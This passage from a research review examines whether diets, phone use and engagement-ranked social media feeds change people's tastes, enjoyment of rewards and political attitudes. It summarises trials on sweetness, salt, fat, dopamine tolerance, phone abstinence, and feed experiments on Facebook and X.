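To measure liking, the researchers made lemonade, custard and cake at five levels of sweetness. Each came in a familiar flavour, such as strawberry or chocolate, and an unfamiliar one, such as elderflower or tamarind, so that a general liking for sweetness would show up even in foods people didn't know. Participants rated every sample from 0 to 100 at the start, three times during the six months, and again one and four months afterwards.

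The three groups' ratings did not diverge at any level of sweetness (p = 0.56). The groups also did not come to differ in how sweet the samples tasted, how much sweet food they took from a breakfast buffet, or how much they weighed. Čad and colleagues had calculated that 147 people would be enough to detect a shift about as large as those reported in earlier taste studies, and 163 completed the six months.

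The main weakness is the narrow gap between the diets. The high group was meant to get at least 40 per cent of its calories from sweet food but got only 27 per cent. Čad and colleagues suggest that people seek a certain balance of sweetness and resist going beyond it. They may be right, but the trial did not test the effects of a very sweet diet. The gap looks wider by weight, since sweet items rose from about 14 to 24 per cent of what the high group ate and drank. The trial is informative about the sort of change that dietary advice could plausibly achieve.

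The Dutch government funded the trial jointly with private partners, including the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever. One of the senior researchers has current funding from Coca-Cola, and another sits on an advisory board for Mars. Companies that sell sweeteners benefit from a finding that eating sweet food does not make people like sweetness more. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and analysed the data before they knew which group was which. The companies could give only non-binding advice, while a committee of outside scientists could give binding advice. These safeguards make it hard to hide an effect, but they do less to prevent a design that makes an effect hard to find. A narrow gap between diets makes an effect harder to find, whatever the reason for the gap.

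The two trials conflict less than they appear to. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues also tested sweetness, using the apple juices, and found no difference between their groups in how much people liked or wanted them, though both groups came to want the least sweet juices less. The shift they reported was in the taste for fat, which Čad and colleagues did not measure.

### Cutting salt and cutting sugar

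The best evidence that diet can change an adult's tastes comes from research on salt. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt*, Bertino and colleagues (1982) put a group of young adults on a low-sodium diet for five months while a control group ate as it liked. Both groups regularly tasted soup and crackers with different amounts of salt. The dieters came to prefer less salt in both foods, while the control group's preferred level did not fall. Crackers also began to taste saltier to the dieters.

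That study was very small, but Blais and colleagues (1986) found the same in a year-long randomised trial, *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride*. They let people salt a cream soup to taste. At the start, those assigned to the low-sodium diet preferred soup that was 0.72 per cent salt. After 24 weeks they preferred 0.33 per cent. Their preference had settled by about the third month and was still at that level at the end of the year.

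People on a saltier diet can also come to like more salt in their food, as happened in a second experiment by Bertino's group cited in *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (Institute of Medicine, 2010). According to the report, people on a low-salt diet usually dislike the food strongly at first, then get used to it, and may eventually find their old food too salty. The Arctic explorer Vilhjalmur Stefansson went through all these stages while living with Inuit groups who did not salt their food.

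Some studies, however, have found no link between how much sodium people eat and how they respond to salty tastes. *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* (Micarelli, Malacrida and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 26 adults with raised blood pressure ate a strictly controlled diet low in sodium and potassium for 13 weeks. Their responses to salty tastes did not change. *Salt taste perceptions and preferences are unrelated to sodium* compared 48 adults and found that those who ate more sodium did not prefer saltier soup. But that comparison relied on diet diaries, and the Institute of Medicine considers urine samples the only good way to measure sodium intake.

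Researchers at the Monell Center in Philadelphia, where much of the work on salt was done, later tried the same approach with sugar. Wise and colleagues (2016), in *Reduced dietary intake of simple sugars alters perceived sweet taste intensity*, compared people on their usual diet with 16 people who, for three months, replaced about 40 per cent of their calories from simple sugars with other nutrients. By the third month, the low-sugar group rated vanilla pudding and a raspberry drink as sweeter than the control group did. Yet the two groups preferred almost the same amount of sugar, which Today's Dietitian gives as 32.4 against 31.2 per cent for the pudding and 13.5 against 13.9 per cent for the drink. PepsiCo helped fund the study, and two PepsiCo researchers were co-authors.

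Other sugar trials had similar results, with some exceptions. In *Reducing free sugar intakes*, changing how much sweet food people ate altered how sweet things tasted to them but not how pleasant they found them. Čad and colleagues found two long trials in which people's preferences shifted, but only for samples much like the drinks they had been given. Those people may have learned to like a particular drink rather than sweetness in general. A trial by Mah and colleagues, summarised in *Taste Plasticity in Nutrition and Health*, suggests something similar. Americans who kept drinking fully sugared soft drinks for six months lost some of their liking for less sweet ones, while those who switched to less sweet versions did not. The same experiment in Mexico found no change.

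The review *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial whose result runs contrary to the idea that sweet tastes increase liking for sweetness. Among people trying to keep off weight they had lost, those who avoided artificial sweeteners for a year came to like sweet foods more, while those who used them did not. Liking was a secondary outcome in the trial, and one of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners.

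### What babies learn to like

Adults' liking for sweetness could be hard to change because it is already set in childhood. Newborns respond to sugar with visible pleasure but are indifferent to salt or reject it. At around four to six months, babies begin to prefer mildly salty water to plain water. This change may be partly due to maturing taste receptors.

Experience also seems to affect how much children like salt. According to the US National Institutes of Health, researchers at Monell found that six-month-olds who had already eaten starchy, salty foods took 55 per cent more salt in a preference test than babies who had not. At preschool age, the same children were more likely to eat plain salt. The researchers did not assign these diets, though, and parents who give a baby salty food probably keep doing so. The preschool result may therefore reflect years of continued exposure rather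 than a lasting effect of the first few months.

Babies can learn particular flavours even earlier. In a 2001 experiment, Julie Mennella and colleagues at Monell randomly assigned pregnant women to drink carrot juice late in pregnancy, carrot juice while breastfeeding, or only water. The babies later tried plain and carrot-flavoured cereal. Compared with the water group, babies exposed to carrot in the womb or through milk made fewer unhappy faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one. Familiarity made one vegetable flavour more acceptable, but the experiment doesn't show that a sweet diet in infancy creates a general taste for sweetness.

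Studies of whether early exposure to sweetness leads children to eat more sweet food have had mixed results. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (Prinz, 2023) cites a systematic review of 13 studies of exposure before birth and in the first six months of life. Six found that exposed children later ate more sweet food, and seven found no difference. Of the ten studies that deliberately changed what babies were given, only three found an increase. Prinz works for the German Sugar Association, but other researchers wrote the review.

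Two studies with long follow-ups come close to answering the question, but neither measured taste. In one, babies randomly assigned to a low-sodium diet for six months had lower blood pressure 15 years later. In the other, people whose first 1,000 days fell under sugar rationing had less diabetes and heart disease almost six decades later. The researchers in the second study suggested that rationing gave people a weaker lifelong liking for sweetness. This is possible, but better health in later life could have many other causes.

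### Why salt might differ from sugar

One plausible explanation is that people are born liking sweetness but have to learn to like salt, and new experience might more easily change a learned taste. But this is a guess based on two tastes, and a liking for fat isn't clearly innate or learned.

Another possibility is that preferences change because perception does. If eating less salt makes food taste saltier, a person needs less salt to get the saltiness they have always enjoyed. An economist like Becker could then say that the person's taste for saltiness had not changed, only the amount of salt needed to produce it. The sugar study counts against this as a general rule, because its participants also found their food sweeter but were not content with less sugar.

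Calories might matter more than flavour. Čad and colleagues planned their three diets to have similar calories per gram and similar amounts of fat, protein and carbohydrate, so the diets differed mainly in sweetness. The two yoghurts had equal calories, but those calories came from different nutrients. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues speculate that a richer diet weakens the signal that the gut sends to the brain when it detects fat, which would make lean food less rewarding. On this account, a diet can change what people want through its nutrients but not through sweetness alone. Salt doesn't fit any such rule, because it has no calories yet produces the clearest shift. According to the Institute of Medicine, several lines of evidence indicate that this shift comes from tasting salt rather than from the body's regulation of sodium.

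There is some evidence that diet also changes how well people perceive fat. Micarelli and colleagues describe a trial in which four weeks of low-fat food made people better at detecting oleic acid, a component of many fats, while four weeks of high-fat food made lean people worse at it. In a separate six-week trial, a low-fat diet made people better at detecting fat, but not sugar or salt. The people who ate the rich yoghurt rated the fattiness of puddings much as before, but the researchers did not test the smallest amount of fat they could detect, so their sensitivity to fat may have changed along with their preferences.

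### When the diet ends

A change in liking counts as a preference shift only if it outlasts the stimulus. The low-salt trials test this by taking a stimulus away. Participants who liked well-salted food stopped eating it, and within about three months they preferred far less salt, so their old preference evidently depended on continued exposure. This is evidence against the view that salty food permanently alters what people want, though the unpleasant first weeks may lead many people to give up before their taste changes. Modern manufacturers probably didn't create the taste for salt either. The Institute of Medicine cites a rough historical estimate that people in France and Britain in 1850 were already eating 4,000 to 5,000 milligrams of sodium a day, which is within the range of many countries now.

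Nobody knows how long the new, lower preference for salt would last if people went back to eating salty food. It probably wouldn't last long, since people on a saltier diet come to like more salt.

Sweetness behaves differently. In the Sweet Tooth Trial, both the low and the high group drifted back to their old intake of sweet food once the researchers stopped supplying their meals. According to Nutrition Insight's *Low sugar diet does not change preferred level of sweetness*, Wise's participants also returned quickly to their previous sugar intake, and food soon tasted no sweeter to them than it had before the diet. The diet had never changed how much sweetness they liked. Confectionery may appeal to an inborn want without changing it, as the rod does with the gull chick. Alternatively, childhood may fix the level of sweetness a person likes, in which case adults are too old to show the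 effect. Trials on adults can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on fat is the least complete. People lost some of their taste for fat-free pudding after eating rich yoghurt for eight weeks, and a month without the yoghurt might have restored it. But Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats used to high-fat food were still less interested in ordinary chow after researchers took the richer food away.

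## Whether strong stimuli dull the enjoyment of ordinary rewards

In *Dopamine Nation* (2021), the Stanford psychiatrist Anna Lembke argues that people who keep seeking intense pleasures come to get little enjoyment from a walk or a meal with friends. She compares pleasure and pain to the two sides of a balance. In her account, a pleasure tips the balance one way and the brain pushes back slightly too far, which feels like a comedown. Repeated intense pleasures leave the balance stuck on the side of pain. Rats that lose interest in chow after weeks of rich food seem to fit this popular theory. Lembke usually asks patients to give up their drug or habit for about four weeks so that the balance can level. Enthusiasts for "dopamine fasting" do something similar with phones, junk food and video games.

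Lembke's theory predicts that exposure to intense rewards lowers the pleasure people take in mild ones, and that abstinence restores it. In the yoghurt trial, people who ate rich yoghurt came to like fat-free pudding less, but those two foods are similar, and the theory covers a much wider range of rewards. If she is right, someone who scrolls through videos every evening should get less pleasure from something as different as a walk.

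Strong stimuli could reduce people's enjoyment of ordinary rewards in at least three ways. One is contrast, where a reward seems worse because it follows a better one. Another is tolerance, where repeated stimulation weakens the brain's response to rewards in general. The third is displacement, where someone enjoys each walk as much as ever but takes fewer walks because watching videos uses up the time. A month of abstinence makes most sense as a treatment for tolerance, because contrast should wear off without such a long break and displacement ends as soon as the person starts taking walks again.

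### A reward after a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for food. Some got 256 pellets and others got 16. When Crespi cut the larger reward to 16, the rats used to 256 soon ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had 16. Running speed shows how much a rat wants food rather than how much it enjoys it, but later experimenters saw a similar effect on drinking. Rats switched from strong to weak sugar water drank less of the weak kind than rats used to it, though their drinking usually recovered within a few days.

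Contrast therefore does disappoint rats, but only briefly. The effect also depends on the animal expecting something better in the same place, and people rarely expect to watch a video when they go for a walk.

The closest experiments with screens measured boredom. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht (2024) gave 159 students ten minutes with a single video they could not skip, and ten minutes with seven shorter videos they could switch between. On a scale from 1 to 7, boredom averaged 3.26 with the single video and 3.72 with the seven. Other students who were asked to imagine the two situations had predicted that switching would be less boring, and 81 per cent said they would rather be able to switch.

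The effect was smaller when 174 students chose their own videos on YouTube (2.49 against 2.74), and they found both ways of watching equally satisfying. It disappeared in a final experiment with American adults of more varied ages (2.38 against 2.40). So switching can make watching slightly more boring, at least for students, but that doesn't mean it makes anything else more boring afterwards.

One of the experiments does bear on what happens afterwards. It used articles instead of videos, and 178 adults read a single long article and also a set of short ones they could skip between:

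| Order | Boredom, first task | Boredom, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Single article, then the set | 2.13 | 2.54 |
| The set, then single article | 2.63 | 3.07 |

People found the single article much more boring if they had just been switching (3.07) than if they read it first (2.13). PsyPost's *New psychology research shows digital switching to avoid boredom often backfires* says switching had raised the level of engagement people wanted, which made the single article feel dull. Tam and Inzlicht suggest contrast as one possible explanation, but also mention that people's moods tend to sink during any dull study.

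The table fits a decline in mood better than a contrast effect. Both groups were about 0.4 points more bored on their second task, whichever task it was, whereas contrast should have produced a bigger rise in the group that moved from the set to the single article. People who began by switching were also about half a point more bored on both tasks than the other group. That might be a lingering effect of switching, or the groups may have differed by chance.

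Tam and Inzlicht also cite a study that recorded people's boredom and phone use every hour at work. People tended to pick up their phones when they were bored and to be more bored after using them. The phone may have made the work seem duller by comparison, but a tedious afternoon could also explain both the phone use and the later boredom.

### Rats on cafeteria food

The best-known evidence for tolerance comes from *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating* (Johnson and Kenny, 2010). The researchers implanted an electrode in each rat's hypothalamus and let the rat work for small pulses of current, which rats find highly rewarding. The weakest current that keeps a rat working is its reward threshold. A higher threshold means the rat needs more stimulation for the same effect, so the test can detect a general dulling of reward unrelated to the taste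 of food.

For 40 days, 11 rats had rich human food for 18 to 23 hours a day, 11 had it for one hour a day, and nine had none. All had unlimited chow. The rats with nearly constant access ate almost twice as many calories as the others and became obese, and their reward thresholds rose steadily. In a separate test, they kept eating rich food when they saw a light they had learned to associate with electric shocks, while the other rats ate less.

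Johnson and Kenny then took the rich food away. The thresholds of the obese rats stayed high for the remaining two weeks of the experiment. In earlier studies of rats withdrawn from cocaine, thresholds had returned to normal in about two days. The obese rats also ate very little chow and lost weight.

This is good evidence that a diet can dull a rat's response to reward, and that the dulling can outlast the diet. But the results from the rats with one hour of access fit the popular theory poorly. These rats had an intense treat every day for 40 days, eating about two-thirds of their daily calories in that hour, yet their thresholds did not rise. The dulling may require constant overeating, or it may result from obesity. Johnson and Kenny acknowledge that daily binges might have had an effect if they had continued for more than 40 days.

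Their explanation involves D2 receptors, a type of dopamine receptor. The obese rats had fewer of them in the striatum, a brain region central to reward. When Johnson and Kenny used a virus to reduce these receptors in other rats, thresholds rose almost immediately in those given rich food but not in those given chow, and neither group ate more than untreated rats on the same diet. Receptor loss therefore seems to make rats vulnerable to dulling without making them overeat. *Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* complicates the explanation further by reporting that mice bred without any D2 receptors are lean.

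Rich diets can also change how rodents respond to other rewards. According to the review *Crème de la Créature*, mice that had eaten a high-fat diet valued ordinary chow less, and chow relieved their hunger less, even two weeks after the diet ended. Cook, Hendrickson and colleagues (2017) note in *Junk food diet-induced obesity increases D2 receptor autoinhibition* that high-calorie diets consistently reduce how much of a stimulant drug rodents take, but can either raise or lower how much alcohol they drink. The stimulant result suggests that rich food can weaken the appeal of an unrelated reward, but stimulants are strong rewards, so the same may not be true of milder ones.

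### Ice cream, juice and milkshakes

The evidence from humans for tolerance to ultra-processed food is weaker than Lustig suggests. He writes that researchers generally accept that people develop tolerance, and disagree mainly about withdrawal.

Much of the evidence comes from brain scans. Burger and Stice (2012), in *Frequent ice cream consumption is associated with reduced striatal response*, scanned 151 adolescents of healthy weight while they tasted a milkshake made with ice cream. Those who ate ice cream more often had a weaker response in the striatum and other reward regions. Nobody had assigned them to eat ice cream, so it may not have caused the weaker response. Their response to the milkshake was also unrelated to how much other energy-dense food they ate, which is hard to reconcile with a general dulling of pleasure.

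Burger later ran a small randomised trial, published as *Frontostriatal and behavioral adaptations to daily sugar-sweetened beverage intake* (2017). Every day for three weeks, 20 adults who rarely drank sweetened drinks had one of two fruit juices, both containing 31 grams of sugar per bottle. Afterwards, the response of the caudate, part of the striatum, to the daily juice had fallen relative to its response to the other juice. People still found the daily juice about as pleasant as before, but found the other juice less pleasant and wanted it less.

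If tolerance reduces pleasure, the juice people drank every day should have lost its appeal first. Instead, the alternative did, which looks closer to what Lembke's theory predicts for ordinary rewards. But both juices were equally sweet, so neither was the milder pleasure, and no group went without juice. Both flavours were also new to the participants, so the novelty of the alternative may have worn off while familiarity kept up their liking for the daily juice.

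Scans like these measure blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of dopamine. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct measurement by Hall's group, which also ran the trials of ultra-processed diets. The researchers injected 50 adults with a radioactive tracer that attaches to D2-type receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so less tracer should attach when the brain releases more dopamine. The researchers scanned each person after an overnight fast and again starting half an hour after a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake.

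On average, the amount of tracer attached to receptors in the striatum did not change (p = 0.62). Stimulant drugs typically reduce it by 10 to 20 per cent. This result undermines the claim that a milkshake floods the brain with dopamine as a stimulant does. The method misses small changes, however, so milkshakes may still release some dopamine. Nicotine is addictive, yet it reduces attachment by only about 5 per cent, and some studies have failed to detect even that.

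A smaller pilot study, *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), did find dopamine release in a sample that included both people of healthy weight and people with severe obesity. Darcey and colleagues suspect that responses found in much smaller samples are false positives.

Neither milkshake experiment followed people through weeks of heavy consumption, so neither directly tests whether tolerance develops. Darcey and colleagues found no reliable link between body fat and dopamine response, though one might expect people with more body fat to have a weaker response if years of overeating had dulled it. Blood-flow scans of heavier people have not given consistent results either. Liu, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Imaging of Taste Perception in Obesity*, describe a comparison of 25 adults in which the heavier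 ones responded less to a milkshake in the caudate but more in the putamen, another part of the striatum. Findings of this kind often fail to replicate. Yokum (2021) describes an attempt to confirm that a strong striatal response to pictures of fattening food predicts weight gain, which it did in only two of six datasets.

Even a reliable scan would not settle whether strong stimuli dull enjoyment, since dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward than with enjoying it. Burger's participants, for example, liked a juice as much as ever even though their brains responded less to it. No study here has shown that intense rewards make people enjoy unrelated mild ones less.

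### Two weeks without mobile internet

If strong stimuli dull the enjoyment of ordinary rewards, people who give up a strong stimulus should gradually enjoy other things more. In several trials, people gave up social media or mobile internet, but most of these trials measured how people felt in general rather than how much they enjoyed other things.

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott and several colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The trial protocol *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Target to Reduce Smartphone Use and Improve Mental Health* reports that their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved slightly, while other measures of well-being did not detectably change. The overall gain was about 0.09 SD. A much larger trial before the 2020 election, also involving Allcott, found that emotional state improved by 0.06 SD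 after six weeks off Facebook and 0.04 SD after six weeks off Instagram, compared with one week off.

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tried a broader restriction. They asked 467 American and Canadian iPhone users to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Half started at once, and the other half served as the comparison group for two weeks before starting.

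Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, but average phone use in the group that started first still fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Their well-being, on a seven-point scale combining life satisfaction with good and bad feelings, rose from 4.65 to 5.05, while the waiting group's rose from 4.45 to 4.54. The difference between these gains, about 0.3 points, is roughly a quarter of the ordinary spread between people. Castelo and colleagues report larger standardised effects, and say the effect on depression is larger than that of antidepressants. But they calculate these effects by dividing the change since the start by how much people's changes varied, without subtracting the waiting group's change. Antidepressant trials compare patients on the drug with others on a placebo.

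Participants also knew what the study was about, and 83 per cent were fairly keen to cut their phone use, so their hopes may explain some of the improvement. But their scores on a test of sustained attention improved too, and hopeful answers are less likely to explain that.

Participants reported how they felt at that moment in reply to text messages sent four times a week. During the first fortnight, the group with the block averaged 6.62 out of 10 and the waiting group 6.02, and mood in the blocked group rose slowly as the fortnight went on. Recovery from tolerance would produce a slow rise, but so would people taking a week or so to find better things to do. Lembke warns patients to expect to feel worse before they feel better. These averages show no sign of an initial drop, though most participants did not abstain completely.

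Displacement has more direct support. People with the block reported spending more time socialising in person, exercising, reading, pursuing hobbies and being in nature, and less time on news, television and online video. In a statistical analysis, these changes accounted for part of the gain in well-being, along with more sleep and a greater sense of self-control and social connection. Because the researchers randomly assigned the block, it very probably caused the change in how people spent their time. The analysis can't establish that those activities improved people's mood, because the researchers didn't randomly assign them and happier people may also go out more.

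Castelo and colleagues asked how much time people spent on these activities but not how much they enjoyed them. A person who takes twice as many walks and enjoys each one as much as before would report the same improvement as a person who takes the same number and enjoys them more. The first case would be displacement, and only the second would support Lembke's claim.

Tam and Inzlicht cite experiments by Dwyer and colleagues, which found that people enjoyed time with others less, and were more bored, when their phones were within reach. But the phones were distracting people during the conversation, so putting them away should help immediately, without a month's recovery.

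The theory also implies that giving something up completely should work better than cutting down. A German trial in *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* compared people who stopped using their smartphones for a week, people who used them for an hour less each day, and people who carried on as usual. Both kinds of restriction raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable in those who had only cut down. The trial relied on people's own estimates of their phone use, and its week of abstinence was much shorter than the month Lembke recommends.

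## Whether engagement-ranked feeds change political attitudes

Researchers who ran trials of giving up phones and apps seldom asked participants what they had come to want. Researchers who run political experiments do ask, because they can use pollsters' long-established questions about parties, candidates and issues. Since 2020, they have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of Americans and then asked them these questions. One common outcome is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. People usually report those feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest).

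### Rearranging Facebook in 2020

Meta let a group of academics change what consenting users saw around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta employees worked on the studies, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

In one experiment, giving some users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December did not detectably change their polarisation or the other political attitudes measured. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce polarisation over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms.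 They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This cut the amount of political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

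The remaining feed experiment tested the "echo chamber" theory, which holds that people grow more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Among 23,377 Facebook users, such posts made up 54 per cent of the feed in the comparison group and 36 per cent in the treated group. The researchers measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each.

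The political content the treated group saw changed less than those percentages suggest. Only about 7 per cent of a typical user's feed was about politics, and about 55 per cent of that came from like-minded sources. At the comparison group's average of 267 posts a day, a user would see about ten like-minded political posts, and cutting them by a third would remove three or four. The treated group also engaged more readily with the like-minded posts they still saw.

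Nyhan and colleagues warned that their participants had already used Facebook for years, and that adding like-minded posts might do more than removing them. But they found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

### What Meta changed during the study

After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the paper had not reported Meta's changes, which altered the feed of its comparison group. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent around the time of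 the changes.

As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed showed 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of such posts throughout the study, Facebook's ordinary ranking would have shown about 78, and the gap would shrink from 41 per cent to 22 per cent. The real correction is probably smaller, because Facebook made the changes nearly halfway through the study.

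Courthouse News reports that Meta told the journal *Science* it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

The criticism applies mainly to what people saw, and it gives no reason to think that the study missed a change in attitudes. But it means the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook.

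### Leaving before the election

Rearranging a feed may be too small a change to affect anyone's politics. The trial from the same project that found slight gains in mood from leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election also measured political attitudes. For this trial, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week.

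Leaving either platform reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.03 SD, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. They could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD on polarisation over issues. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, by the equivalent of about 1.3 per cent of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this result narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

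People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news and were less politically active, mainly online. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election whose results on news knowledge were consistent with those of earlier studies.

An effect of 0.03 SD is tiny for one person, but affective polarisation in the United States has grown by only about 0.02 SD a year since 1978. The earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterms, found a clearer effect, with polarisation over issues falling by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one platform matters less during a presidential campaign, when people encounter politics wherever they get their news. The questions in the two studies also covered different issues.

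### Moving hostile posts up and down

Meta's experiments sorted posts by date, by source or by whether someone had reshared them, so they didn't distinguish hostile posts from civil ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, published in *Science* in 2025. They used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, without the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as animosity towards the other party or opposition to working with it, and a post with at least four counted as hostile.

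The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra hostile posts, matching the user's own politics, for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler than a separate comparison group (0.17 to 4.79).

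Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The two shifts were oddly similar in size, though, given that one treatment cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the other raised it by only 23 per cent. Adding hostile posts may have a larger effect than removing them, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected was true of like-minded content, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

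People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and people who saw more felt angrier and sadder. These differences were no longer significant in a survey the day after the experiment ended, and the change in feelings towards the other party might have faded soon afterwards too.

Neither treatment detectably changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Milli and colleagues found that the engagement ranking they audited showed people more hostile posts than a chronological list did, but X may not need those posts to hold its users' attention.

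### Switching X's algorithm on

Piccardi and colleagues showed the effects of deliberately changing how hostile a feed is, but they did not compare X's own algorithm with a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the feed they had.

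The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their original feed. For the political attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Switching on (1,206 people) | Switching off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
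| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25 per cent thought the investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, switching off should have moved the combined index 0.12 SD to the left. The actual estimate differs from that by about 0.14 SD, nearly three times its standard error, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance.

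Gauthier and colleagues attribute this result to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. It showed 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off did not change whom they followed.

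Suppose a man who has used the chronological feed for years turns on the algorithm, sees posts from an activist he has never heard of, and follows her. If he later turns the algorithm off, her posts will still reach him. Someone who has used the algorithm all along already follows several such people, so turning it off leaves much of their political reading in place. In the small group who let researchers record their feeds, switching the algorithm on left people with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds. The same process could explain why switching to the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook users in 2020, since they had spent years following accounts that the algorithm recommended.

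This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the full sample suggests. The effect of switching on the algorithmic feed was estimated from 1,206 people, and only 556 of them let the researchers see whom they followed. People who chose a chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than those who didn't. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they read.

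The researchers also surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, before anyone who had switched the algorithm on could switch it off again. The new opinions would probably last because of the accounts people followed, but the experiment did not test this directly.

The experiment also does not show that optimising for engagement pushes people to the right in general. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, which fits ranking by engagement, but the feed's political lean may depend on the platform's users or owner. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, though an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved.

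### Five other ways to rank a feed

If changing a feed's ranking can make people colder towards the other party, it might also make them warmer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The first ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties, and the fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

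Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people became cooler towards their own party. The second ranking (0.042 SD) and the added news (0.044 SD) had significant effects individually, and the effects of the other three were in the same direction. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

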